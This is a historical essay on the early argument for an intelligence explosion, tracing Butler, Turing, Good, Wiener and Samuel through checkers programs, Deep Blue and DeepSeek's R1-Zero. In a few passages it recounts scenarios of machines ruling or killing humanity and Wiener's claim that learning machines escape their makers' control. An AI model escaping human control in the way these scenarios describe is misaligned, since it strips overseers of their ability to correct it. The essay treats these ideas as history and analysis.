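# The early argument for an intelligence explosion, from machines that do a job to machines that think about it

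## The argument and where it was first made

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design machines better than themselves. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on German naval codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

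Most of the idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the name. Between 1863 and the early 1970s, a sheep farmer, a playwright, several mathematicians and a British Treasury official publicly discussed machines that think. They disagreed about whether a machine intelligent enough to do its job would stay confined to that job.

### A chain of five claims

The case that it would not stay confined runs through five claims:

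1. A machine can do more than its makers tell it to do.
2. Skill at one task extends to other tasks.
3. The machine can come to understand its own construction and situation.
4. It can design better machines.
5. The gains come quickly and pass to other machines.

No early author stated all five steps together. The full argument is a reconstruction from the work of people who mostly supplied one or two steps each, often while arguing about something else (evolution, the nature of thought, the future of office work). In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lukeprog (2012) compiled a timeline of such arguments for the forum LessWrong and similarly found that the ideas changed over decades as one person after another took them up.

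People who reject the argument's opening claim usually rely on the obedience objection, the view that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Generalisation means doing well on tasks or in situations that a system's makers did not build or train it for. Situational awareness is the degree to which a system knows what it is, how people made it and the circumstances it is working in. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain helps to produce the next. An intelligence explosion is that process running fast.

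How fast an intelligence explosion could run depends partly on the returns to research, meaning how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. It also depends on bottlenecks, which are inputs, such as computing power or experiment time, whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are. Present systems are often measured by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

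The argument can fail at several steps. A machine could exceed its instructions and still be good at only one thing, as a chess program can. It could be good at many things but make no progress on machine design. Or it could design better machines, with each improvement harder to find than the last, so that growth would be too slow to call an explosion. The claim about self-understanding doesn't quite fit the argument, because it covers two kinds of knowledge. To design a better machine, a system needs to know how machines like itself work, but it doesn't obviously need to know that it is one of them, or who is running it and why. The second kind probably matters more to whether people could keep control than to whether the growth would happen.

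Moderate doubts also add up. Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all five together a chance of about 33%.

### Butler's letter of 1863

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He wrote it in the upper Rangitata district of Canterbury, as Primrose (1960) pointed out to the same newspaper in *Butler and Mesopotamia*. The letter applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery.

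He proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, after the vegetable and the animal. They had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, at "gigantic strides" compared with the slow progress of plants and animals. They also had an equivalent of natural selection, in which people kept and improved the machines that served them. His example was the watch, a small and refined descendant of the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century. He thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.

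In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Butler added that people were daily giving machines a self-regulating power that would do for them what intellect had done for humanity. He concluded that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected machines to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, and he thought people might be better off tame than wild. Near the end, he called for every machine to be destroyed, and wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection proved that people's servitude to machines had already begun.

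In his 1863 version of the argument, Butler claimed that machines were improving quickly and would come to rule people, but he barely suggested that machines would design other machines. In his account, people do the improving. He wrote that the work of making new machines "will always remain in our hands", though a few lines later he allowed that machines might eventually acquire reproductive organs of their own, since people wanted them to and machinery was already helping to make machinery.

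It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant the argument. He expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). When reviewers read those chapters as mockery of Darwin, Butler denied it and told Darwin that his real target was a theologian's book of arguments from analogy. By that account, the earliest statement of the argument was partly meant to show how analogy can mislead. This is a reason not to assume that Butler simply believed the argument's conclusion, though it does not make the conclusion false.

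### Robots and electronic brains

The Czech writer Karel Čapek brought the theme to the theatre with *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged in 1921. The play introduced the word "robot" for its manufactured workers, who eventually kill nearly all of humanity. Within a few years it had played in New York and London.

Real machines entered the debate after the Second World War. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, dates the public announcement of the US Army's ENIAC, an early large-scale electronic computer, to 14 February 1946. According to Edmund Berkeley's popular 1949 book *Giant Brains*, ENIAC was the first machine to reach 5,000 additions a second. News stories called it an "electronic brain" and a "man-made robot brain". IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* partly attributes these descriptions to the engineers, who presented ENIAC as an autonomous, intelligent machine and kept the six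 women who operated it out of view.

The phrase "giant brain" may have caught on a little later. A contributor to SIGCIS, a mailing list for historians of computing, quickly checked the *New York Times* and found only one example before 1949, in a headline from August 1947. Charles Yood, a historian of science at Penn State, suggests that the metaphor helped people make sense of computers and also frightened them, so much that the business-machine industry mounted a public relations campaign, with testimony before Congress, against the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs.

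Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, traced the same discussion on BBC radio. On 9 November 1946, Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist, announced on air a computer at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He hoped that it would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines did, but his example was only that it could do one thing if a result was greater than 7 and another if it was not. A month later, the mathematician Douglas Hartree told listeners that "electronic brain" was the wrong name, because the programmer had to decide every possible course of the calculation in advance.

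This was a fair description of the machines people had. A computer of about 1950 stored numbers in numbered places and worked through a list of coded instructions. In 1950 Turing gave the example of the instruction 6809430217, in which 17 is the code for adding the number in place 6809 to the number in place 4302 and putting the result back in 4302. Eight years later, Time's *Machines with Experience* still described computers as able to solve difficult equations in fractions of a second but unable to learn by experience, listen to human speech or get information out of a reference book.

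None of the broadcasters Jones studied claimed that existing machines were seriously brain-like, but they disagreed about whether machines of that type might ever become so. The early argument extrapolated from equipment that could do almost none of what the argument described, and its proponents knew this.

### From Turing's broadcast to Good's papers

The mathematician John von Neumann suggested in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949 that automata above a certain level of complexity could produce others more complex than themselves. lukeprog considers this very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

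Turing took the subject to a general audience on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced in Manchester. Each guest gave a talk, which a panel then discussed. The regulars included the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) set out to refute the saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He proposed starting with a comparatively simple machine and educating it, through a suitable range of experience, until it could deal with far more kinds of situation.

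The Turing Digital Archive dates the typescripts of this talk only to about 1951. Turing gave another broadcast on thinking machines on 15 May 1951, but on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow network. Jones cites estimates for 1949 that put the Third Programme's share of the domestic radio audience at 1% and the Home Service's at 39%.

At the end of the *'51 Society* talk, Turing said that machines would probably not take long to overtake people once machine thinking had started. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon* for what would come next, treating Butler's half-satirical chapters as a serious reference. In Turing's account, machines advance quickly because they learn and converse with one another, but none of them designs another machine.

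The National Physical Laboratory held a conference called *Mechanisation of Thought Processes* at Teddington, near London, from 24 to 27 November 1958. History of Information's *The First International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence* counts it as the first of its kind and puts the published proceedings at nearly 1,000 pages. Brain scientists played a large part, and Science Museum Group's *Proceedings of the National Physical Laboratory Symposium 'Mechanisation of Thought Processes'* lists papers on the senses, nerve nets, animal learning and medical diagnosis.

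Time covered the meeting for ordinary readers. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology believed there was nothing special about intelligence or creativity. Stanley Gill of the computer maker Ferranti expected machines to learn surgery by watching surgeons, and then to surpass them. J. H. H. Merriman, a deputy director at the Treasury, thought machines would replace clerks and middle-rank executives but that high executives would always be needed. Lucien Mehl, of the French National School of Administration, wanted a human judge to review any legal decision a machine made.

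Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem was perhaps the least optimistic, but even he agreed that an appropriate machine could do whatever a human being can. He doubted that a machine would search a mass of literature and extract the relevant information within "the next two or three decades", and he was arguably right about that timescale. According to the magazine's account, the speakers at Teddington disagreed more about dates and about which decisions people should keep than about what machines could do in principle.

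Good wrote down the design claim the next year, in "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata" (a perceptron is an early kind of artificial neural network). In the passage lukeprog quotes, people put a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one, and an "explosion" follows. In 1960 the journal *Science* carried an exchange between Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, who disagreed over whether a machine can go beyond its programmers' intentions.

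Good returned to the subject in 1962 with "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", in an anthology of what he called partly baked ideas. According to a footnote reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good's 1965 paper grew out of two talks to specialists, one at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the other at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. About four of the paper's fifty-odd pages are about ultraintelligent machines and their value. Much of the rest is a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning.

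Good defined the machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so his definition assumes a point that a sceptic would want him to argue for. He also wrote as an advocate, and opened by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and in 1970 he was still proposing that someone start an association to consider it.

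### Language models and agents

Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely use vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's language models loosely fit that description, though they owe little to his theory of the brain. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The same network can translate and do algebra without anyone writing a separate routine for each.

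An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. Usually, a language model runs in a loop. The model produces a command, such as a web search or code to run. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce the next command.

These systems routinely handle speech and reference books, two things the computers of 1958 could not. Learning by experience is more complicated, because most of a model's abilities come from training and its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A lesson from one job generally carries over to the next only if the software saves it as a note or the developer retrains the model.

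## Can a machine do more than it is told?

The obedience objection applies to the first claim in the argument, and if it is right, the later claims hardly matter. A machine that can do only what people tell it to do will design a better machine only if someone already knows how to instruct it to do so.

### From Lovelace to a conference cliché

The objection that a machine can do only what it is told usually starts with Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who wrote in the early 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Many later readers met her words through Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

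Turing pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace's statement does not contain the word "only". Most of the restriction comes from her first sentence, and her second describes an engine that could do a great deal. The limit she describes also depends on what people know how to order, so it could change as they learned more.

Douglas Hartree, the mathematician who had objected on the radio to the name "electronic brain", quoted the passage in 1949. He added that it did not rule out equipment that would think for itself, or that could acquire something like a conditioned reflex and learn from it. But the machines built or planned in Lovelace's time, he said, did not seem to have this property. Turing agreed. Both men took her remark as a fair report on the evidence she had, rather than as a limit on all machines.

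Turing then argued that if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too, given a suitable program and enough storage and speed. A digital computer moves from one definite state to another, and a table can list which state follows from each state and input. A second computer with enough storage can hold that table, look up each step and so copy the first machine's behaviour. The argument is sound, but it is conditional and doesn't show that any digital computer can originate something.

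By the 1950s the objection had become a cliché. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled hearing at computing symposia that a computer will do only what people program it to do, "except when it goes wrong". Computers went wrong very often in those days, he wrote, but still did nothing intelligent. He thought the saying had been useful for explaining computers to newcomers. It was becoming less convincing by 1962, because programs could now play checkers and prove simple theorems.

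### Turing on surprise and on teaching

One version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work had not just grown from a seed that a teacher had planted. He preferred to answer another version, that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could contradict it from experience. Machines often surprised him because he worked out too hastily what they would do, made risky assumptions, and had forgotten them by the time the experiment was over.

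Turing's reply that machines often surprise him is weak as it stands, because a leaking roof can also surprise its owner. He expected his critic to say that the machine deserves no credit for such surprises, and he mostly answered that this objection led back to the question of consciousness, which he had already discussed.

His explanation of the mistake is much better. He thought the objection relied on a false assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind which knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move. Finding that move takes work, and a machine that does this work can produce something its programmer did not have.

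Elsewhere in the paper Turing gave a small example that fits here, though he used it against a different argument. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that took up only 1,000 units of storage. If someone gave it a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. Turing had specified everything the program did, and an observer still could not forecast it. (Turing himself could have, with the program in front of him and enough patience.)

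Turing's main reply concerned machines that learn. He guessed that a machine would need up to about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in the imitation game, where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might fill that much storage in fifty years, provided they never threw anything away. He suggested writing a program for something like a child's mind instead, and then educating it.

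Part of the machine's education would use rewards and punishments. Its builders would design it to become less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Turing added that this method alone would be far too slow because each signal carries so little information, so the teacher would also need some language for giving orders.

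Turing thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Someone using a computer for an ordinary calculation wants a clear picture of its state at every moment. A teacher doesn't have that picture, so he found it strange to say that the machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

Turing himself raised an apparent paradox in the idea of a machine that learns. A machine's rules of operation are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, so how can learning change them? He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and that learning changes other, more temporary rules, which the basic ones allow to change. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change under it.

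Goncalves (2020) traces Turing's imitation game to a controversy with Hartree, Michael Polanyi and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. But Turing had little evidence to offer them. In 1950 his best reply to the obedience objection depended on machines that nobody had built. He had taught one child machine "a few things", but by a method too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments.

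### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Arthur Samuel built a checkers program at IBM that could learn. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine play were enough for a computer to learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program.

The program chose its moves by looking several turns ahead. It listed its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on, then scored the position at the end of each sequence. It worked backwards from these scores, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and the opponent the one with the lowest. It could not search every sequence to the end of the game, because checkers has roughly 500 billion billion possible positions.

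Samuel tried two ways for the program to learn. In one, rote learning, the program stored positions it had met along with their scores from its search. When a later search ended at a stored position, that position's score already included several turns of looking ahead, so the program was in effect searching further. At first it moved aimlessly when it was winning, because a quick win and a slow one had the same score. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for every turn it lay in the future. After the program had stored about 53,000 positions, Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

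In learning by generalisation, the program changed its scoring formula, which was a weighted sum of features of the board. Suppose the formula gives 3 points for each extra piece and 1 point for each extra move available. If the program has one more piece than its opponent but two fewer available moves, the position scores 3 − 2 = 1. If a search several turns deep scores the same position at 4, the quick score was too low. Over many such cases, the program gives more weight to the features that counted in its favour and less to those that counted against it.

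The program did this while playing a copy of itself. One version adjusted its weights after every move, and the other kept its weights fixed. If the adjusting version won, the other copied its weights. If not, the program made large changes to the adjusting version's weights and the two played again. Good amateurs called the resulting player "tricky but beatable". It was decent in the middle of the game and weak at the beginning and end, almost the reverse of the rote learner.

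Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction, and a redundant and incomplete list of features that people thought were relevant to the game. He did not tell it how much weight to give each feature, or even whether the feature was good or bad.

The reputation of Samuel's checkers program later far exceeded its skill. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's publicity called one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes an unflattering analysis of that game by Jonathan Schaeffer, who checked the moves with Chinook, his own much stronger program. The game was a draw until Nealey gave away a king at move 16. The program then blundered badly at move 25, but Nealey missed the reply that would have saved him. He won the rematch, played by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two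 contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a greatly improved program that still could not outplay masters.

For the obedience objection, though, where the program's skill came from matters more than how good it was. A desk calculator beats its maker at arithmetic, and nobody thinks it has gone beyond its instructions. Samuel could not have told his program the right weights, because he did not know them, and the program found usable ones by playing. But it could only weigh features that he had put on the list and had no way to add new ones.

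### A proof that a person found

As further evidence, Good wrote in 1962 that some machine proofs were better than anything the programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal.

Call the triangle AOB, with O at the top and OA = OB. Students often draw an extra line from O down to the base and compare the two halves. Euclid's own proof extends the two sides below the base and compares larger triangles. The proof that Good credited to a program draws nothing. It compares the triangle with its own mirror image, as if AOB and BOA were two different triangles:

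- Side OA of triangle AOB matches side OB of triangle BOA, and they are equal.
- Side OB of triangle AOB matches side OA of triangle BOA, and they are equal.
- The angle between those sides is the same angle in both triangles.

If two sides of one triangle and the angle between them equal those of another, the triangles are congruent, which means that all their matching parts are equal. The angle at A in the first triangle matches the angle at B in the second, so these angles are equal, which completes the proof.

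No computer seems to have discovered this proof. Deakin (2016) traced its history in *From Pappus to today*, and ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) reports what he found. Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher who had spoken at Teddington, said in a 1981 *New Yorker* interview that he had produced the proof himself, "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". Pappus of Alexandria had found it around 320 AD, and Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician, made fun of it in the nineteenth century. WordDisk's *Pons asinorum* calls the story of the machine's discovery persistent folklore and adds that Minsky had not known of Pappus's version.

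Good's point might still partly hold. If Minsky really followed mechanical steps, then they produced a proof that nobody had designed them to produce. But a mathematician simulating a machine by hand can easily steer it towards an elegant proof without noticing, so this is poor evidence that the steps would have been enough on their own. Good would have done better to cite a proof from the working geometry program that IBM researchers had by then. It had more than fifty proofs on file, and the researchers doubted that any but the brightest high-school students could have solved its harder problems with the same preparation.

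### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May, he wrote that people used this belief to dismiss Samuel Butler's warnings and that it gave them false comfort. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

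Wiener's main evidence was Samuel's checkers program. The simplest game-playing machine scores each move with a fixed formula, and an opponent soon finds it rigid. A learning machine reviews its earlier games and calculates which weights would have best fitted the ones that were won, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener said such a machine needed 10 to 20 hours of play to become clearly better than its programmer, somewhat more than Samuel had reported. He granted that the program's set of features was rigid and its endgame clumsy, but he thought it showed originality, both in tactics that people might not foresee and in the detailed weighting of its strategy.

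Wiener allowed that people might always be able to understand a machine's behaviour in the end. But he worried that understanding it could take much longer than the machine's operation, so human criticism might come too late to be useful.

Samuel, who had written the program that was Wiener's best example, replied on 16 September. He thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. In passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he said that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, except for the occasional malfunction (the same exception as in Good's cliché). Any intentions it seems to show, he said, are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer set.

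Samuel and Wiener disagreed little about the program itself, but they used "told" in different senses. Samuel wrote in his 1959 paper that the program learned to play better than he did, and Wiener never suggested that it ran on anything but instructions and arithmetic.

In Samuel's view, people have told a machine to do something if the act follows from rules they supplied. By this standard, his checkers program did only what it was told. Samuel wrote the rule for changing the weights, the computer applied it, and anyone with records of every game could in principle have checked each change by hand.

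For Wiener, people have told a machine to do something only if they specified the act, or at least foresaw it. By this standard Samuel did not tell his program how much to value mobility, because he could not have predicted the weight it would end up with. Good had suggested a similar test in 1959. He thought people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

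Samuel was right that there is no magic in the machine and that its makers remain responsible for it. He seems to have cared most about responsibility. In a letter and the drafts filed with it, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and complained of people who blamed the computer for human failings. But his argument does not support the reassurance he drew from it. A programmer who supplies every rule can still be unable to predict what the rules will lead to, and the outcome is no safer because a person wrote them.

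The obedience objection limits what machines can achieve only if it is about foresight, and Wiener was right about foresight. He overstated his case when he wrote that learning machines "most definitely escape" the completely effective control of their makers. Samuel's program could output only checkers moves, and Samuel could turn it off. Some of Wiener's other examples have little to do with originality. He described a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner because someone programmed it for maximum production. That factory does exactly what its owner told it to, in both senses of "told", but the owner asked for the wrong thing.

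Samuel ended by arguing that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He evidently expected readers to reject both, but Turing had already taken the second possibility seriously. He compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion, where each function that turns out to be mechanical is another skin to remove, and there may be nothing at the centre. Someone who accepts that picture can agree with everything Samuel says about machines and add that it applies to people too. A checkers program can't settle this part of the dispute, because it is about people.

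### Armer and the obedient slave

Two weeks after Samuel's reply, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, wrote up a collection of arguments against machine intelligence. A bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011) dates Armer's "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" to 30 September 1960 at RAND and to March 1963 in the magazine *Datamation*. Armer wanted sceptics to tolerate the research more than he wanted to convert them. He treated intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions, so a machine could have some of it without matching a person.

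Armer's catalogue included the objection that machines only obey, which he called the "obedient slave" argument. He was willing to grant that they only obey, but replied that no one had shown a limit to what people can tell a machine to do. If someone can tell a machine to learn, or to look for a proof, its obedience is no longer a reason to expect little from it.

Taken literally, the reply is a bit too strong, because mathematicians, including Turing, had shown that computers have some limits. For any given computer, there are yes-or-no questions about the behaviour of other computers that it will answer wrongly or never answer. But as Turing also said, nobody has proved that human minds are free of such limits, so the result doesn't establish the difference between people and machines that the objection depends on.

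The more serious limit was practical, because people often can't say how they do things. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, an article for *Fortune*, quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT on how people recognise patterns. A person sorts what he sees into kinds, they wrote, but the basis for the sorting is often unknown even to him, and too complex to spell out. A researcher who wanted a machine to do the same had to spell it out anyway. This is the most useful form of the obedience objection, and it is close to Lovelace's own wording because it depends on what people know how to order. It also explains why learning matters so much to the reply. If a machine can learn, people no longer need to state the rule and only need to recognise a good result, which is far easier for many tasks.

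### A reasoning model in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a technical report that described a language model called R1-Zero. The researchers began with a model that had learned to predict text. They gave it mathematics and programming problems, with a prompt asking it to reason before answering. A simple program rewarded it for correct final answers and for setting out its work in the required format. At this stage the researchers showed it no examples of good reasoning and deliberately did not tell it to check its work.

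As training went on, R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer, and it more often went back over earlier steps and tried different approaches when one failed. The researchers reported that these habits emerged from the rewards and that they had not programmed them. During training, R1-Zero's average score on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

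R1-Zero closely resembles Samuel's program in that people specified what counted as success and the training found a way to achieve it. R1-Zero was not limited to a short list of features that someone had written down, but it did not start from nothing. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues found that the model DeepSeek started from already produced some of this self-checking before any reward training. It had presumably learned to do so from text in which people correct themselves. The rewards may have strengthened a habit the model already had.

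Samuel could fairly say that people had put this behaviour into R1-Zero. But those people were millions of writers who were not giving instructions to a machine, and DeepSeek's researchers did not know in advance which of the writers' habits the model would show. Developers do not have to specify a behaviour before a machine can show it, as Samuel's own program had largely demonstrated by 1959. However, no result from R1-Zero or any other program could disprove his claim about intentions, because he counted whatever follows from a programmer's rules as indirectly the programmer's own intention.

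## From one task to many

Samuel's program became better at checkers than Samuel, but it could do nothing else. The argument's second claim is that skill at one task extends to others, and people had little reason to believe this from the machines of the time. In his talk for *The '51 Society*, Turing said that most commercial machinery was for "some very specific job", which it did quickly and reliably, often repeating the same operations. He could see why this persuaded many people that a machine could not think for them, but he replied that mathematical logicians already knew of possible machines that would do something very close to thinking, such as checking a formal proof.

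### One machine for every calculation

In 1936, Turing showed that a calculating machine could have more than one purpose. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* points out that engineers at the time thought in terms of building different machines for different purposes. Turing described a single machine that could imitate any other, given a table of its rules. He later used the same idea in his argument about the Analytical Engine.

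A drinks machine that charges two coins, for example, needs only two rules. If it holds no coin and someone inserts one, it moves to the state "one coin". If it holds one coin and someone inserts another, it releases a drink and returns to the state "no coin". An engineer could build these rules out of levers and springs, or write them as a two-line table for a general machine to follow. With a different table, the same general machine could run a set of traffic lights.

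A universal machine can carry out any calculation that any other calculating machine can, given the right program and enough storage and time. By the end of 1945, groups in Britain and the United States had started building electronic ones.

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, Turing (1951) explained universality. He said that a computer would not replace a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope, but could replace any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. He then asked whether a machine could ever imitate a brain, according to an account of the script in The Aperiodical (2018). If a brain works in a way that a computer could calculate, some program would make the computer behave like that brain.

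A program for a job can be possible even though no one has written it. In his 1950 paper, Turing compared a computer to a clerk who follows rules in a book, which someone has to change whenever the clerk moves to a new job. The computers of 1951 could do many jobs only because programmers worked out how to do each one and wrote the rules for it.

A computer could in principle search for the program itself by trying every possibility, but there are far too many. About 1.3 × 10³⁰ different programs are 100 binary digits long, roughly the length of twelve letters of text. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, and would also need a way to recognise the right one. Universality therefore removes one objection to the second claim, the objection that a machine must by its nature have a single job, but it gives machines no practical way to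 pick up new skills. Turing proposed teaching the machine, and others soon forecast how far teaching could go.

### Gill's surgeon

At the Teddington conference of 1958, Stanley Gill of Ferranti predicted that machines would learn highly skilled work. In Time's paraphrase, he thought nobody could build such complex abilities into a machine from the start. A machine that composed music might learn by doing, and its style would vary with the music it had "listened" to. A machine for surgery or air traffic control would first have to watch human surgeons or controllers, and could take over once it reached their level of experience and intelligence. It would then keep improving until it far surpassed them.

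He imagined that the surgical machine would watch its own incisions and stitching through television cameras, monitor the patient's blood pressure and breathing, and work much faster than a human surgeon.

This forecast is weakest in the step from matching surgeons to surpassing them. A machine that only copies surgeons might be faster and more consistent, but it has no obvious way to become much better than the best of them. To go further, it would have to learn from the results of its own operations, as Samuel's program learned from its games. This is harder in surgery because a patient may take months to recover, for reasons that have little to do with how well the machine operated, while a game of checkers ends within minutes in a clear win, loss or draw.

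Gill's forecast is also less general than it looks. He expected one method of learning to work for music, surgery and air traffic, but he did not claim that a machine trained in surgery would know anything about music. Every profession could have its own machine without any machine being able to do a second job.

### Good's lizard, baby and Newton

Good was interested in a machine that could learn almost anything. In his 1962 essay, he described stages towards it and compared their costs.

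Good argued from evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. If time is a fair guide to difficulty, most of the difficult work was done before humans existed. He therefore suggested that the main difficulty for engineers might be matching a small lizard, even though it cannot play draughts (checkers). They would have to match its "latent intelligence", by which he seems to have meant the basic capacity to learn. A lizard's small brain holds this capacity back.

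Good thought that once engineers had a machine with a lizard's intelligence, they could probably reach a baby's latent intelligence at many times the expense. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would then take them to the baby Newton and beyond. Suppose the lizard machine costs $1 million, the baby machine costs 50 times as much, and the last increase is 5%. The baby machine then costs $50 million and the baby Newton $52.5 million. These figures are invented, but they show why Good expected an extraordinary machine intelligence to follow soon after an ordinary one.

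The machine would still need an education, and Good expected its teachers to train it much as people train a baby, by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it.

Newton's brain was presumably about the same size as other people's and made of the same parts, so hardware for a Newton would plausibly cost little more than hardware for anyone else. But an engineer would still have to find out what made Newton different, and that could be expensive. The argument's premise about evolution is weaker. Evolution was not directed at producing mathematicians, and lizards may have come long before people because most animals had little use for more intelligence, rather than because a lizard's brain is the hard part to develop.

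Good himself raised another difficulty, that a brain above a certain size might have "insuperable problems of organisation", as a company or a country can. This would explain why people are not more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations, for example that a larger head would make the human body top-heavy, which is no problem for a machine.

Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, machines would be "fantastically useful" for looking things up and for other work that needs a modest intelligence and an immense memory. They would translate languages and write music and poetry very quickly, but most of the results would seem uninspired when judged by the standards of gifted people. Good guessed that there was no such ceiling, but even in his pessimistic case, one machine does many different things.

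### Decades of narrow programs

For several decades after Good wrote, the most impressive programs each did one thing. Chess is the clearest example, because some researchers had expected that a machine would need much broader abilities to play it well. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs to prove theorems, suggested that anyone who could build a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect.

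IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, described it in *Deep Blue* (2002). The machine used 480 special chips that generated chess moves, and searched more than 100 million positions a second. It scored positions on about 8,000 features, such as the king's safety. Grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves.

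Almost none of this would have helped Deep Blue to play checkers. Its chips generated chess moves, its features described chess pieces, and its prepared openings were for chess. Only the general method of looking ahead would have carried over, which Samuel's checkers program already used in the 1950s. Deep Blue's engineers would have had to alter the machine even for a small change to the rules of chess, such as counting stalemate as a win, whereas Kasparov could have adjusted in a moment.

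Machines turned out to need little of what people use to play chess well. A person who plays chess can also learn rules from a conversation, make plans and notice when a familiar idea applies somewhere new. IBM's engineers built none of these abilities into Deep Blue because it could beat Kasparov without them.

At first, machine learning produced a general method but narrow machines, much as Gill had forecast. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published results for AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. They used the same learning procedure for all three games and gave it only the rules. But they trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go.

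### Training one model on everything

Developers of language models instead trained one network on a huge mixture of text. The network's only task in this training is to predict the next fragment of text, but it picks up other skills because accurate prediction requires different skills in different texts. Predicting what follows "347 + 218 =" requires addition, and predicting what follows a French sentence and the words "in English" requires translation.

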